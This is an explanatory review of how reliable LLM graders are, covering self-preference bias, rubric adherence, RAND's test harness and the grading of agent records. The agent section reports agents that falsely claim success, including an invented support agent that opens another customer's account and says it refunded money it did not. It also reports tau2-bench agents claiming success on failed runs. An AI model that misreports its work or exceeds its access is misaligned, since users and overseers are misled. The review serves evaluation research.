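The apparent bias compares how a grader rates its own family's answers with how it rates other families' answers. This makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look neutral, but the other graders also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The corrected measure compares how different graders rate the same answers, and by this measure Yi's grader is about as biased as Qwen's. The corrected figure is still only a difference between graders, and some of it may come from the other three favouring their own families.

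Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models by comparing answers of similar quality:

1. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the 20 models' answers to 100 prompts on a 10-point scale. Two answers to a prompt counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.
2. Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Its own-choice rate is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times.
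3. The model also compared equally good answers from two other models. The baseline is the share of these pairs in which it twice picked the one that the researchers had designated as the target.
4. Self-preference is the own-choice rate minus the baseline.

| Grader | Own-choice rate | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
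| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Seven graded poorly, picking the better answer in fewer than 80% of easy pairs. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' by more than 8 points, and three were in between. Developers therefore cannot assume that a capable grader is neutral, or that a biased one favours its own answers.

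Subtracting the baseline probably does not remove general preferences for style or length, although the paper says it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a preference for long answers helps the target as often as it hurts it. The baseline then mostly measures how consistent the grader is when the order changes. If a model writes long answers and prefers long answers from any source, that preference would still appear as self-preference.

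The matching is also imprecise. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap, so some answers treated as equally good probably differed in quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried asking the grader which answer was better on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then choosing the answer that won on most of them. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Much of that average reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

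Another explanation for apparent self-preference is that graders are unsure about questions they cannot answer themselves. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing a grader's own wrong or inferior answers with another model's bad answers to the same questions. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But on one set of open-ended prompts, Gemma 2 9B was still 22.9 percentage points more likely on average to choose its own inferior answer than another model's.

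If a grader accepts wrong answers to hard questions whichever model wrote them, giving it a reference answer may help more than switching to a grader from another model family.

Graders can favor their own output even when a rubric's criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether code would pass tests whose real results were known. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. That ratio compares rare errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, measured against the majority verdict of five graders. In a separate test on following instructions, a panel of graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate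 it.

Developers should also hide the names of the models from the grader. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. Hiding names does not stop developers from optimising a model's outputs to score well with a particular grader.

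### Estimating several biases at once

A regression can separate a grader's strictness, a model's quality and a grader's preference for particular models. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe how to do this. Suppose a person and two LLM graders score many answers from two models, and Grader A and Model A come from the same company, as do Grader B and Model B. Their average scores out of 10 are:

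| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Grader A | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Grader B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The regression splits each score into four parts:

score = overall average + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader with this model

The overall average is 6. Grader A's average is also 6, so its grader effect is 0. Model A's average is 6.5, so its model effect is +0.5. Without any favouritism, Grader A should therefore give Model A 6.5. It gives 7, so the last term is +0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for Grader A with Model B. For Grader B, the terms are −0.5 with Model A and +0.5 with Model B. Both terms are zero for the human.

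The human scores put Model A ahead by one point. Grader A doubles this lead, and Grader B erases it. Grader B is also one point stricter than the human on average, which by itself does not affect the ranking. Without the human scores, the difference between the graders would not show whether one or both were biased.

A spreadsheet is enough for a table this small. A regression is useful when graders have scored different sets of answers, or when several biases overlap. Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Because scores from 1 to 10 are ordered categories, their model adds up the effects on a hidden continuous scale and estimates where on that scale one score ends and the next begins.

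For pairwise grading, the regression predicts the probability that one answer wins, and it can include the difference in length as a term. Suppose it estimates that every 100 extra tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) add 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. An answer with 200 extra tokens would then win an otherwise even comparison about 60% of the time. Estimating the same effect for human raters shows whether they reward extra length too.

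The method can also explain low agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially after the researchers adjusted for each grader's average strictness. The graders had mostly agreed on which answers were better but had used different parts of the scale.

All the data in the paper are simulated, so it demonstrates the method but does not show how biased real graders are. A length effect in a regression can partly reflect quality, so the regression does not replace the padding test.

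### Checking whether verdicts follow the rubric

A grader may also base its overall verdict on something other than the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Four graders compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

The paper's first measure, schematic adherence, is the share of variation in the overall verdicts that a regression can predict from the five criterion scores. The researchers fitted a simple weighted sum and a more flexible formula, and used whichever predicted more. The rest is unexplained:

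| Grader | Unexplained, with reasoning | Unexplained, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.9% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 70.8% | 87.4–90.5% |

A grader could have a high unexplained share even if it followed the rubric. The prompt told graders to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question, and a single regression cannot fully capture weights that change from question to question. Random variation also adds to the unexplained share. But if 90% of the variation is unexplained, a reader cannot work out from the criterion scores why one model won. These graders are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

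The second measure, psychometric validity, combines two properties. Internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is how closely the scores for one criterion agree across questions. Discriminant validity is whether different criteria measure different things. The researchers rescaled and averaged the two, then lowered the result for criteria that the grader often failed to score. Scores for correctness, completeness and style were consistent, with an alpha of about 0.90 or more, but the graders hardly distinguished these criteria. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93.

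Such high correlations could mean that a grader's five scores all reflect a single overall judgment of the answer. They could also arise because models that are better on one criterion tend to be better on most of the others. To tell which, a developer can add a factual error to an answer without changing its style or length. The correctness score should fall while the style score stays about the same.

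These problems don't show up in Arena-Hard's final ratings. After the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which give each model one number based on its wins and losses, the five criteria explained almost 100% of the variation in ratings. Combining hundreds of verdicts removes much of the noise, so an orderly ranking isn't evidence that the grader applied the rubric to individual answers.

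## Generating the tests automatically

Testing a grader on altered answers requires many of them, and they are slow to write by hand. The Judge Reliability Harness, open-source software that RAND released in February 2026, uses language models to write them. Dev and colleagues used it to test four graders on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable throughout. But most of their tests had only ten items, and on one benchmark the graders did about as badly on unchanged text as on altered text.

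### Why RAND built the harness

Dev and colleagues call for more testing tools because developers now use LLM graders so widely. Developers who check a grader usually compare it with people on a small sample, but the resulting agreement rate doesn't show how the grader would react to a paraphrase or a longer answer. Dev and colleagues conclude in the paper that "more tooling is needed" to test graders efficiently. They are more cautious in their abstract for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where they write that more tooling "may be needed". On RAND's page for the software, they add that simple graders with a rubric have done as well as more complex ones, so reliability should come before complexity.

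### From one answer to a set of tests

The harness needs the grader's instructions, its rubric and a file of answers with known labels. It then works in five steps:

1. It loads the answers and converts them to a common format.
2. A language model alters each answer in a specified way.
3. A second model checks that the altered answer deserves its intended label. A person can then accept, edit or reject it.
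4. The grader under test scores the altered answers.
5. The harness compares the verdicts with the expected labels and reports pass rates and costs.

The tests, which RAND's *Reliability Tests* defines in more detail, fall into these groups:

| Test | What changes | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The content is reversed, but the topic and structure stay | The opposite |
| Layout | Extra blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | The same |
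| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | The same |
| Length | A longer or shorter version with the same facts | The same |
| Repeat | Nothing | The same |
| Synthetic scores | A new answer for each score on the scale | The target score |
| Agent failure | Messages in an agent's record, so that it breaks the rubric | Fail |
| Agent success | Few or no messages, so that the record meets the rubric | Pass |

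Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" and, under the rubric, a reply passes only if it says they don't. The original reply is "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only work against bacteria." A label flip might produce "Yes. Bacteria cause colds, and antibiotics work against them", which should fail. A paraphrase might produce "Antibiotics won't help, because they kill bacteria and a cold is a viral infection", which should pass.

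Three graders would then do as follows:

| Grader | Original | Flipped | Paraphrased | Label-flip test | Paraphrase test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Pass | Fail | Pass | Right | Right |
| Passes everything | Pass | Pass | Pass | Wrong | Right |
| Fails everything | Fail | Fail | Fail | Right | Wrong |

The last grader is perfectly consistent but still fails the paraphrase test, because the harness compares the grader's verdict with the expected label rather than with its verdict on the original reply.

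The other tests need more steps. For synthetic scores, a model writes an answer meant to earn a particular score, such as 2 out of 6. If the validating model gives it a different score, the harness tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the writing more varied. For agent records, one model plans which messages to change, another rewrites them, and a third keeps a summary so that later edits fit earlier ones.

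RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* lists four modes, which cover pass-or-fail grading and scoring on a scale for both single answers and agent records. None covers pairwise grading, so the harness does not test for position bias.

### Results for four graders

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In early trials on agent records, Sonnet's score often contradicted its written reasoning, so they used Claude Opus 4.5 instead for those records.

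PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models produce harmful content, and FORTRESS focuses on national security and public safety. AgentHarm does the same for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. To limit costs and manual review, the researchers picked ten items from each of the first three benchmarks and 16 from AgentHarm. For the first three, GPT-4o mini altered the answers and Gemini 3 Pro validated them. When Gemini 3 Pro returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini validated its own alterations instead.

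The next table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four graders. A dash means the paper gives no average for that test.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, text unchanged | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Extra blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
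| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Synthetic scores | 68.0% | – | – |

The averages for each grader are below. The paper reports cost in dollars per percentage point of accuracy, and the last column converts this into the total for all four benchmarks.

| Grader | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm | Total cost |
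|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% | $4.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% | $2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% | $5.10 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no grader was reliable on every benchmark. They also found that graders were more fragile on PERSUADE's six-point scale than on pass-or-fail tasks, and that changes in layout reduced reliability more than changes in wording or meaning. Llama, the cheapest of the four graders, tended to be the most reliable.

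### How far ten items can go

If a grader gets 7 out of 10 items right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. The other samples are still small: HarmBench apparently had 15 items per test, since its rates are mostly multiples of one fifteenth, and the synthetic-score test on PERSUADE had 31. The harness can calculate confidence intervals, but the paper's results tables do not include any.

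Running many small tests also makes it likely that every grader will do badly on at least one. A grader with a 90% chance of being right on any item would still have an 83% chance of scoring 70% or less at least once in 24 independent tests of ten items each. Bad luck alone can't explain the real graders' results, since each scored 40% or lower on at least one test. The finding that no grader was reliable on every test therefore holds for these items and labels, but the reasons for the failures are much less certain.

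Llama's lead is at most weak evidence that it is the best grader. It came first or joint first on three benchmarks and a close second on the fourth, but its lead over GPT-4o on FORTRESS was only 9 percentage points. All four graders are also old now, so their ranking is little help in choosing a grader today.

About 80 items would narrow the interval around a 70% pass rate to roughly 10 points either way. At the rates in the table, grading eight times as many items would cost $2 to $41 per grader. Human review would cost more, because applying eight tests to 80 items produces 640 altered answers to read.

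### Whether formatting caused the failures

On PERSUADE, the graders matched the expected score on 37.5% of the unchanged duplicates and on 35% to 52.5% of the reformatted essays. The low match rates on reformatted essays therefore cannot be attributed to formatting, because the graders disagreed with the expected scores just as often on the unchanged duplicates.

Claude's results show how a consistent grader can fail these tests. The published averages and ranges imply that it matched the expected score for only 20% of the unchanged duplicates, but its scores on them had a 0.94 correlation with the expected scores. This pattern fits a grader that ranks essays well but is too strict or too lenient. If it gives an essay a 4 where the expected score is 3, and also gives every reformatted version a 4, it fails every layout test even though layout doesn't affect its scores.

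Extra blank lines may still affect the graders' scores. The scores were off by an average of 1.30 points with extra blank lines, compared with 0.83 on the duplicates, 0.68 with indentation and 0.50 with extra spaces. A larger test of blank lines would be worthwhile, and a short script could add them without changing the words.

The evidence that changing the layout disrupts graders more than changing the wording comes mainly from HarmBench, where reformatted answers scored 7 to 18 points below the duplicates, a difference of one to three items out of 15. On FORTRESS, however, paraphrases and label flips had the lowest scores. Dev and colleagues also suggest that typos are more likely to disrupt graders than changes in meaning are, but none of their tests added typos.

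A better measure would count how many more verdicts change than when the same grading prompt is simply repeated, as Yorke did for reworded prompts. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a tool that starts this way, by grading the unmodified items several times. The tool can also alter the grader's prompt and rubric, whereas RAND's harness mainly alters the answers.

### Scales, pass-or-fail verdicts and label flips

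Raw agreement makes graders look worse on PERSUADE than on the pass-or-fail benchmarks partly because a random guess matches one of six scores about 17% of the time and one of two verdicts about 50% of the time. Corrected for those chance levels, average agreement is 0.37 on PERSUADE, 0.30 on HarmBench and 0.41 on FORTRESS. The real chance levels depend on how common each label is, but these results don't clearly show that graders do worse on a six-point scale than on pass-or-fail verdicts.

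The paper also reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the expected scores on PERSUADE, but only for the synthetic-score test. On paraphrased essays, the correlation was 0.96 for GPT-4o but 0.54 for Llama, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.33 for Claude.

The 50% on FORTRESS label flips is the most worrying result, because a coin flip would do as well. Either the graders missed obvious reversals or the rewritten answers did not warrant the opposite label. The second explanation is plausible because the paper says the rewritten answer must break the rubric or invert the label, while the documentation says it must contradict the original. For example, changing "clockwise" to "anticlockwise" in instructions for picking a lock contradicts the original but still helps a burglar, so a safety grader should not change its verdict. Reading the ten items would show which explanation is right.

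### AgentHarm

On AgentHarm, one test used 16 records edited to break the rubric, and the other used 16 records meant to satisfy it.

| Grader | Bad records failed | Good records passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |

Opus missed more of the planted failures, and Gemini rejected more of the good records. Dev and colleagues interpret this as two different weaknesses, but each difference is only three records and could easily be chance. The best panel of three graders got 29 of 32 records right, the same as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

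These tests depended heavily on people. Reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 records meant to fail and in 2 of the 16 meant to pass. The main reason was that GPT-4o edited the records, and its safety training limited its ability to write harmful behaviour. Fully automatic generation may therefore work worst for safety benchmarks, because the most important failures to test are those a model is trained not to write.

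### Testing the prompt with item response theory

The harness can show that a grader's scores are wrong, but not whether the prompt or the rating scale is the cause. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two causes in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They keep the answers fixed and make small changes to the grader's prompt, such as adding typos or line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms.

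Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from exam results. Choi and colleagues use it to estimate the quality of each answer from a grader's scores. The probability that the grader gives an answer a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, β_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the grader distinguishes answers near that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but θ stays the same. If θ is 1, α is 2 and β_4 is 0.5, the answer has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt raises β_4 to 1, the same answer's chance falls to 50%.

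The diagnosis has two phases. The first needs no human labels and uses two measures:

- **Prompt consistency** starts from how much estimated quality varies among answers with the same score. It measures how far this spread differs between versions of the prompt, as a standard deviation divided by the mean. A value up to 0.10 is acceptable.
- **Marginal reliability** is the share of variation in the quality estimates that reflects differences between answers instead of uncertainty in the estimates. At least 0.70 is acceptable.

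Choi and colleagues tested seven graders, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. For summaries, which were graded on four qualities, 9 of the 28 combinations of grader and quality met both thresholds. For dialogue, which was graded on five, only 2 of 35 did. For images, none did, and prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

Some of this apparent sensitivity may be random, because the design does not separate the effect of wording from changes that occur when the same input is run again.

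To fix graders that are sensitive to the prompt, Choi and colleagues recommend a more detailed rubric and step-by-step reasoning in their slides for the ICML conference. In their tests on dialogue, more detailed instructions improved average consistency for all seven graders. Adding reasoning improved it further for four graders but made it worse for the other three, including GPT-4o-mini, whose inconsistency score more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33.

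The paper recommends a different rating scale when marginal reliability is low. The slides show reliability rising from 0.66–0.77 on the original scales to 0.92–0.94 on a five-point scale, but the first range includes two pass-or-fail qualities that the second leaves out. For the three qualities tested on both scales, the averages started between 0.71 and 0.86, so the gain is smaller but still clear. This gain also weakens the paper's claim that low marginal reliability points to a basic limitation of the model, since a finer scale was enough to raise it.

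The second phase compares the grader's quality estimates with estimates from human scores. It measures whether the grader spreads answers over a wider or narrower range than people do, and how far apart the two distributions are. For text, the graders' estimates mostly rose with human scores, so Choi and colleagues call the mismatch one of calibration, which rescaling can fix. But the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.5, and linear rescaling doesn't change a correlation. It can correct a grader that is too generous overall, but it can't improve how the grader ranks answers. For images, the correlation with human scores was close to zero, so the graders were probably judging something different from what people judged.

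A grader that scored every answer by its length could still pass the first phase, but the harness's length tests would be more likely to reveal the problem.

### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM graders that does not require any synthetic answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

1. Run the grader several times on the same output and calculate how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
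2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
3. Use several graders. Separate graders can each score one criterion, and at least two different models can score the same output.

The first two parts overlap with the validation protocol from Norman and colleagues. Giving each criterion its own grader is meant to stop good formatting or polished prose from raising the score for accuracy. If the criteria are separate, that would address the near-identical scores across criteria that Feuer and colleagues found.

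Google suggests that comparing two grader models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. This works only if just one of the graders changes. In RAND's AgentHarm test, adding graders did not improve on the best single grader.

| Method | What varies | Where human labels come in | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's harness | The answers | Known labels for the original answers | Sensitivity to the prompt |
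| Choi and colleagues | The grader's prompt | Second phase only | Sensitivity to irrelevant changes in answers |
| Google's guidance | The run or the grading model | Second part | Which features of an answer mislead the grader |

For a developer with a limited budget, Google's first two parts are the best place to start, because they use real outputs and produce the baseline that the harness results lack. Altered answers are more useful once the developer knows that the grader makes errors and wants to find out why.

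### Models writing and checking the tests

When one model writes the test, another validates it and a third takes it, all three may share blind spots. In the RAND study, GPT-4o mini wrote altered answers that GPT-4o graded, and Gemini 3 Pro validated items that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. According to RAND's *Developer Guide*, the harness also uses its grading templates during validation. If a template is misleading, the validator and the grader may make the same mistake, and the test will record the grader's wrong verdict as correct.

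Validation can also make the test too easy. The harness keeps trying until the validating model agrees with the target score, so it keeps only answers whose quality a model can recognise. On PERSUADE, the graders matched the expected score for 68% of these answers, compared with 37.5% of the unchanged essays. Part of the gap may be because the synthetic answers are spread evenly across the scale, so more of them are very good or very bad.

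Models validate some kinds of altered text better than others. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two models checked edits to 529 reviews that had human labels. They rejected 84% of the edits that had failed, but also half of the correct ones, some of them for clumsy wording or other changes that the human labels did not cover. Removing the rejected edits raised the share of correct ones from 83% to 94%, but the tests that remained may not be typical.

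Errors planted in mathematical reasoning are easier to check. For *FaithformBench* (2026), a model tried to make 12,784 reasoning steps invalid, and a panel of three models judged that it had succeeded on 97.8% of them. People then labelled 219 of the steps and disagreed with the panel on nine, seven of which the panel had judged more strictly.

Judging whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning falls somewhere in between. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o and human experts agreed on 94% of the altered questions they checked, with a weighted kappa of 0.68. Nearly all the alterations kept the necessary information, and such an imbalance tends to lower kappa.

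In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) examined whether synthetic tests can replace human labels when choosing between evaluation methods. They had a model damage reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They then ranked automatic metrics, such as counts of shared words, by how closely their scores followed the damage, and compared this ranking with one based on human judgments.

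The two rankings correlated above 0.9 for some sets of Czech and Slovak questions. The correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for summaries, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage, and from 0.27 to 0.51 for translation from English to Icelandic. Synthetic tests can therefore pick good metrics for some tasks, but a developer needs at least a few human labels to know whether a new task is one of them. None of the metrics in the study was an LLM grader. Eigler and colleagues consider circularity a critical problem mainly when the same model writes the tests and does the grading.

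### What human review repairs

A reviewer can catch an altered answer that does not deserve its intended label, as the AgentHarm edits show. But review is optional in the harness, and it only helps if it is careful. The reviewers made no edits for the other three benchmarks because the altered answers appeared to do what the tests required. These answers included the FORTRESS label flips on which the graders scored 50%.

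*Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to check the errors it plants in research agents' work. Annotators see the original and altered versions side by side and mark each alteration as valid, invalid or ambiguous. They also check that the original did not already contain the error. If it did, the grader should fail both versions, so an unchanged verdict would not be a mistake.

The original labels need checking too. Chen and colleagues point out that automatic stress tests assume a benchmark's labels are correct. If an essay's expected score is wrong, every paraphrased or reformatted version has the same wrong expected score, and an accurate grader fails on all of them. Accepting or rejecting the altered versions does not fix this, because each one can be faithful to an essay that was labelled wrongly.

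Reviewers who can see the intended label may also tend to agree with it. A safer method is to have two people grade a random sample of the original and altered answers, mixed together and without labels. If their verdicts on the FORTRESS label flips matched the expected labels, the 50% would be evidence against the graders. Otherwise, the developer would need to rewrite the test before using it to choose a grader.

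## Grading the records of AI agents

Most of the checks described so far assume that the grader reads a short answer. An AI agent leaves a record of its messages, its tool calls (commands to other software) and their results. A record can run to thousands of lines, and a single line may show whether the agent succeeded or broke a rule. The agent also writes part of the record, including the closing summary, which can be false. The files, database entries or accounts it leaves behind are sometimes better evidence of what it did.

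### One record, two verdicts

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to cancel order 1182 and refund the $40 to their card. This invented record is much shorter than a real one:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 1182 | Open, $40 paid by card |
| 2 | Open another customer's account | Name, address and past orders |
| 3 | Cancel order 1182 | Cancelled |
| 4 | Refund $40 | Error: card expired |
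| 5 | Write to the customer | "I've cancelled your order and refunded your $40." |

A grader that reads only the closing message passes the agent. A program that checks the end state finds a cancelled order but no refund, and fails the agent. Neither catches the fault in step 2, where the agent looked at an account without changing anything in the database. A grader that reads the whole record could catch both faults, but in a real record they might be hundreds of lines apart.

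False claims like the one in step 5 are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 records from tau2-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failed runs.

LLM graders were bad at telling these false successes from real ones. Advani tried five models with several prompts and measured how often a grader rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the record lacked the closing message. It scored 0.58 on the full record, so the message may have misled it. All five models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

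A simple classifier trained on the words in labelled records scored 0.83 on new tasks. Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of records for review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best LLM grader finds 13%. This comparison is unfair because the published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test records but about 46% of the grader's. At 46%, even a perfect grader that flagged 10% of records could find only 22% of the false successes.

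### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with experts on 1,302 records of agents using websites, drawn from four models and five benchmarks. Six experts judged whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself pointlessly. On the subset of records labelled by two experts, the two agreed about success 89% of the time.

None of the 12 LLM graders reached 70% precision, which is the share of passes that were correct. The benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 84%, but they passed only 56% of the truly successful runs. The best LLM grader by precision, GPT-4o, passed 83% of them. The two methods therefore err in opposite directions, as the success rates on the benchmark WebArena show:

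| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both the grader and the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

Some of the graders' errors came from relying on the agent's account. In one task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right product, and the grader accepted this. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the grader wrote that the agent had bought it.

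### AgentJudgeBench

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders can judge an agent's choice of tool calls. They generated 3,808 workflows, each with a request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of two to five calls. They also rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty by making it vaguer. Five models planned the calls, and six LLM graders scored each plan on its choice of tools, the tools' arguments and order, and how fully the plan covered the request.

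The paper's main measure, alignment, is how close a grader's scores are to those of a program that compares the plan with the reference:

alignment = 1 − |program's score − grader's score|

Verma and colleagues report that every grader working without the reference on hard requests reached a ceiling of 77% to 82% on plans from four of the five models. Their results table shows a wider range for those four models, from 76% to 85%. But the graders performed alike, differing by at most 4.3 points on plans from any one model.

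This ceiling measures how close the graders' scores came to the program's, not the share of verdicts that were right. If the program gives a plan 0.8 and the grader gives it 1, alignment is 80%. A grader that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the average quality of the plans. The prompt without the reference told graders to give full marks by default, which may explain some of the similarity between the graders. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points on plans from the two weakest models but by at most 1 point on the others. They conclude that the ceiling for capable models comes mainly from the difficulty of the task.

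Showing graders the reference had mixed effects. Across all difficulties, it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4, mainly because of the easier requests. On hard requests, averaged over the five planning models, it raised alignment by 1 to 5 points for five of the six graders and lowered it by less than a point for Gemini.

Verma and colleagues found that, on medium and hard requests, Gemini's alignment was the same whether they gave it the correct reference or one from an unrelated workflow. They suggest that the strongest graders follow the reference too rigidly and penalise valid alternatives, but if Gemini had done this, the wrong reference should have lowered its alignment much more than the correct one did. Perhaps having any reference made it stricter.

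A structured rubric also helped only sometimes. Asking for a separate score on each criterion, instead of a free-form assessment, raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of grader and planning model. For another pairing, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Developers can check for this by testing a rubric on the hardest records they expect to grade.

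The program is an imperfect standard too. One person checked its scores on 120 hard workflows and agreed with 93% of them, but with only 82.5% of the scores for arguments, where the program penalised harmless extras. QwQ-32B matched the program best but came fourth when graders were compared with the person's verdicts instead. The plans were also very short, so the benchmark does not test whether a grader can find one bad step among thousands.

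### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An end-state check is useful only if it accepts the right states. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compiles common faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers outcome validity (a pass means that the agent completed the task), task validity (only an agent with the relevant skill can complete the task) and reporting. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assesses, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

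The checklist requires end-state checks to accept every state that a successful agent could produce, to cover things that should stay the same as well as things that should change, and to be hard to pass with a trivial action. Tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, failed the last requirement. In 38% of its airline tasks, the request was deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks, which was enough to beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35% overall.

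End-state checks can also be too strict. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because the live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

To meet the checklist, a benchmark with an LLM grader needs evidence that the grader is accurate, consistent, in agreement with people and resistant to manipulation. WebArena used an LLM grader for some tasks without validating it, and the grader accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A".

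A year later, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that such faults were still common. Three experts reviewed 496 records from four benchmarks of tool use and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts:

| Benchmark | Scored by | Records | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Retail | Checks of the database and messages | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Program that compares calls and end states | 200 | 20.0% |
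| MCP-Atlas | LLM grader | 89 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM grader | 95 | 30.5% |

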